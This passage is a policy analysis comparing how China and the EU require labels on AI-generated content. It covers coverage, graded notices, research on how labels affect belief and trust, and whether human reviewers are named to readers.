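China's rules require visible labels on far more content than the EU's do, including chatbot text and posts by private users. If platforms labelled nearly all AI content, a missing label would become a more reliable sign that a person made something. The graded platform notices also show viewers how strong the evidence of AI use is, which none of the EU's three icons does.

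But China's approach labels a lot of harmless and accurate material. In the Chinese experiment with food and disease posts, a label made accurate posts less believable but had no such effect on false ones. Services there also label so many items that people may stop paying attention. Labels may also mean something different to a public that trusts AI. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The students in Henan trusted bots more when a short label identified them.

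Neither China's system nor the EU's puts the name of the person who checked an article where readers will see it. In China, reviewed and unreviewed articles can carry the same AI label. In the EU, a reviewed article carries no AI label, and readers who want to know who is responsible for it have to look for the publisher's contact details.
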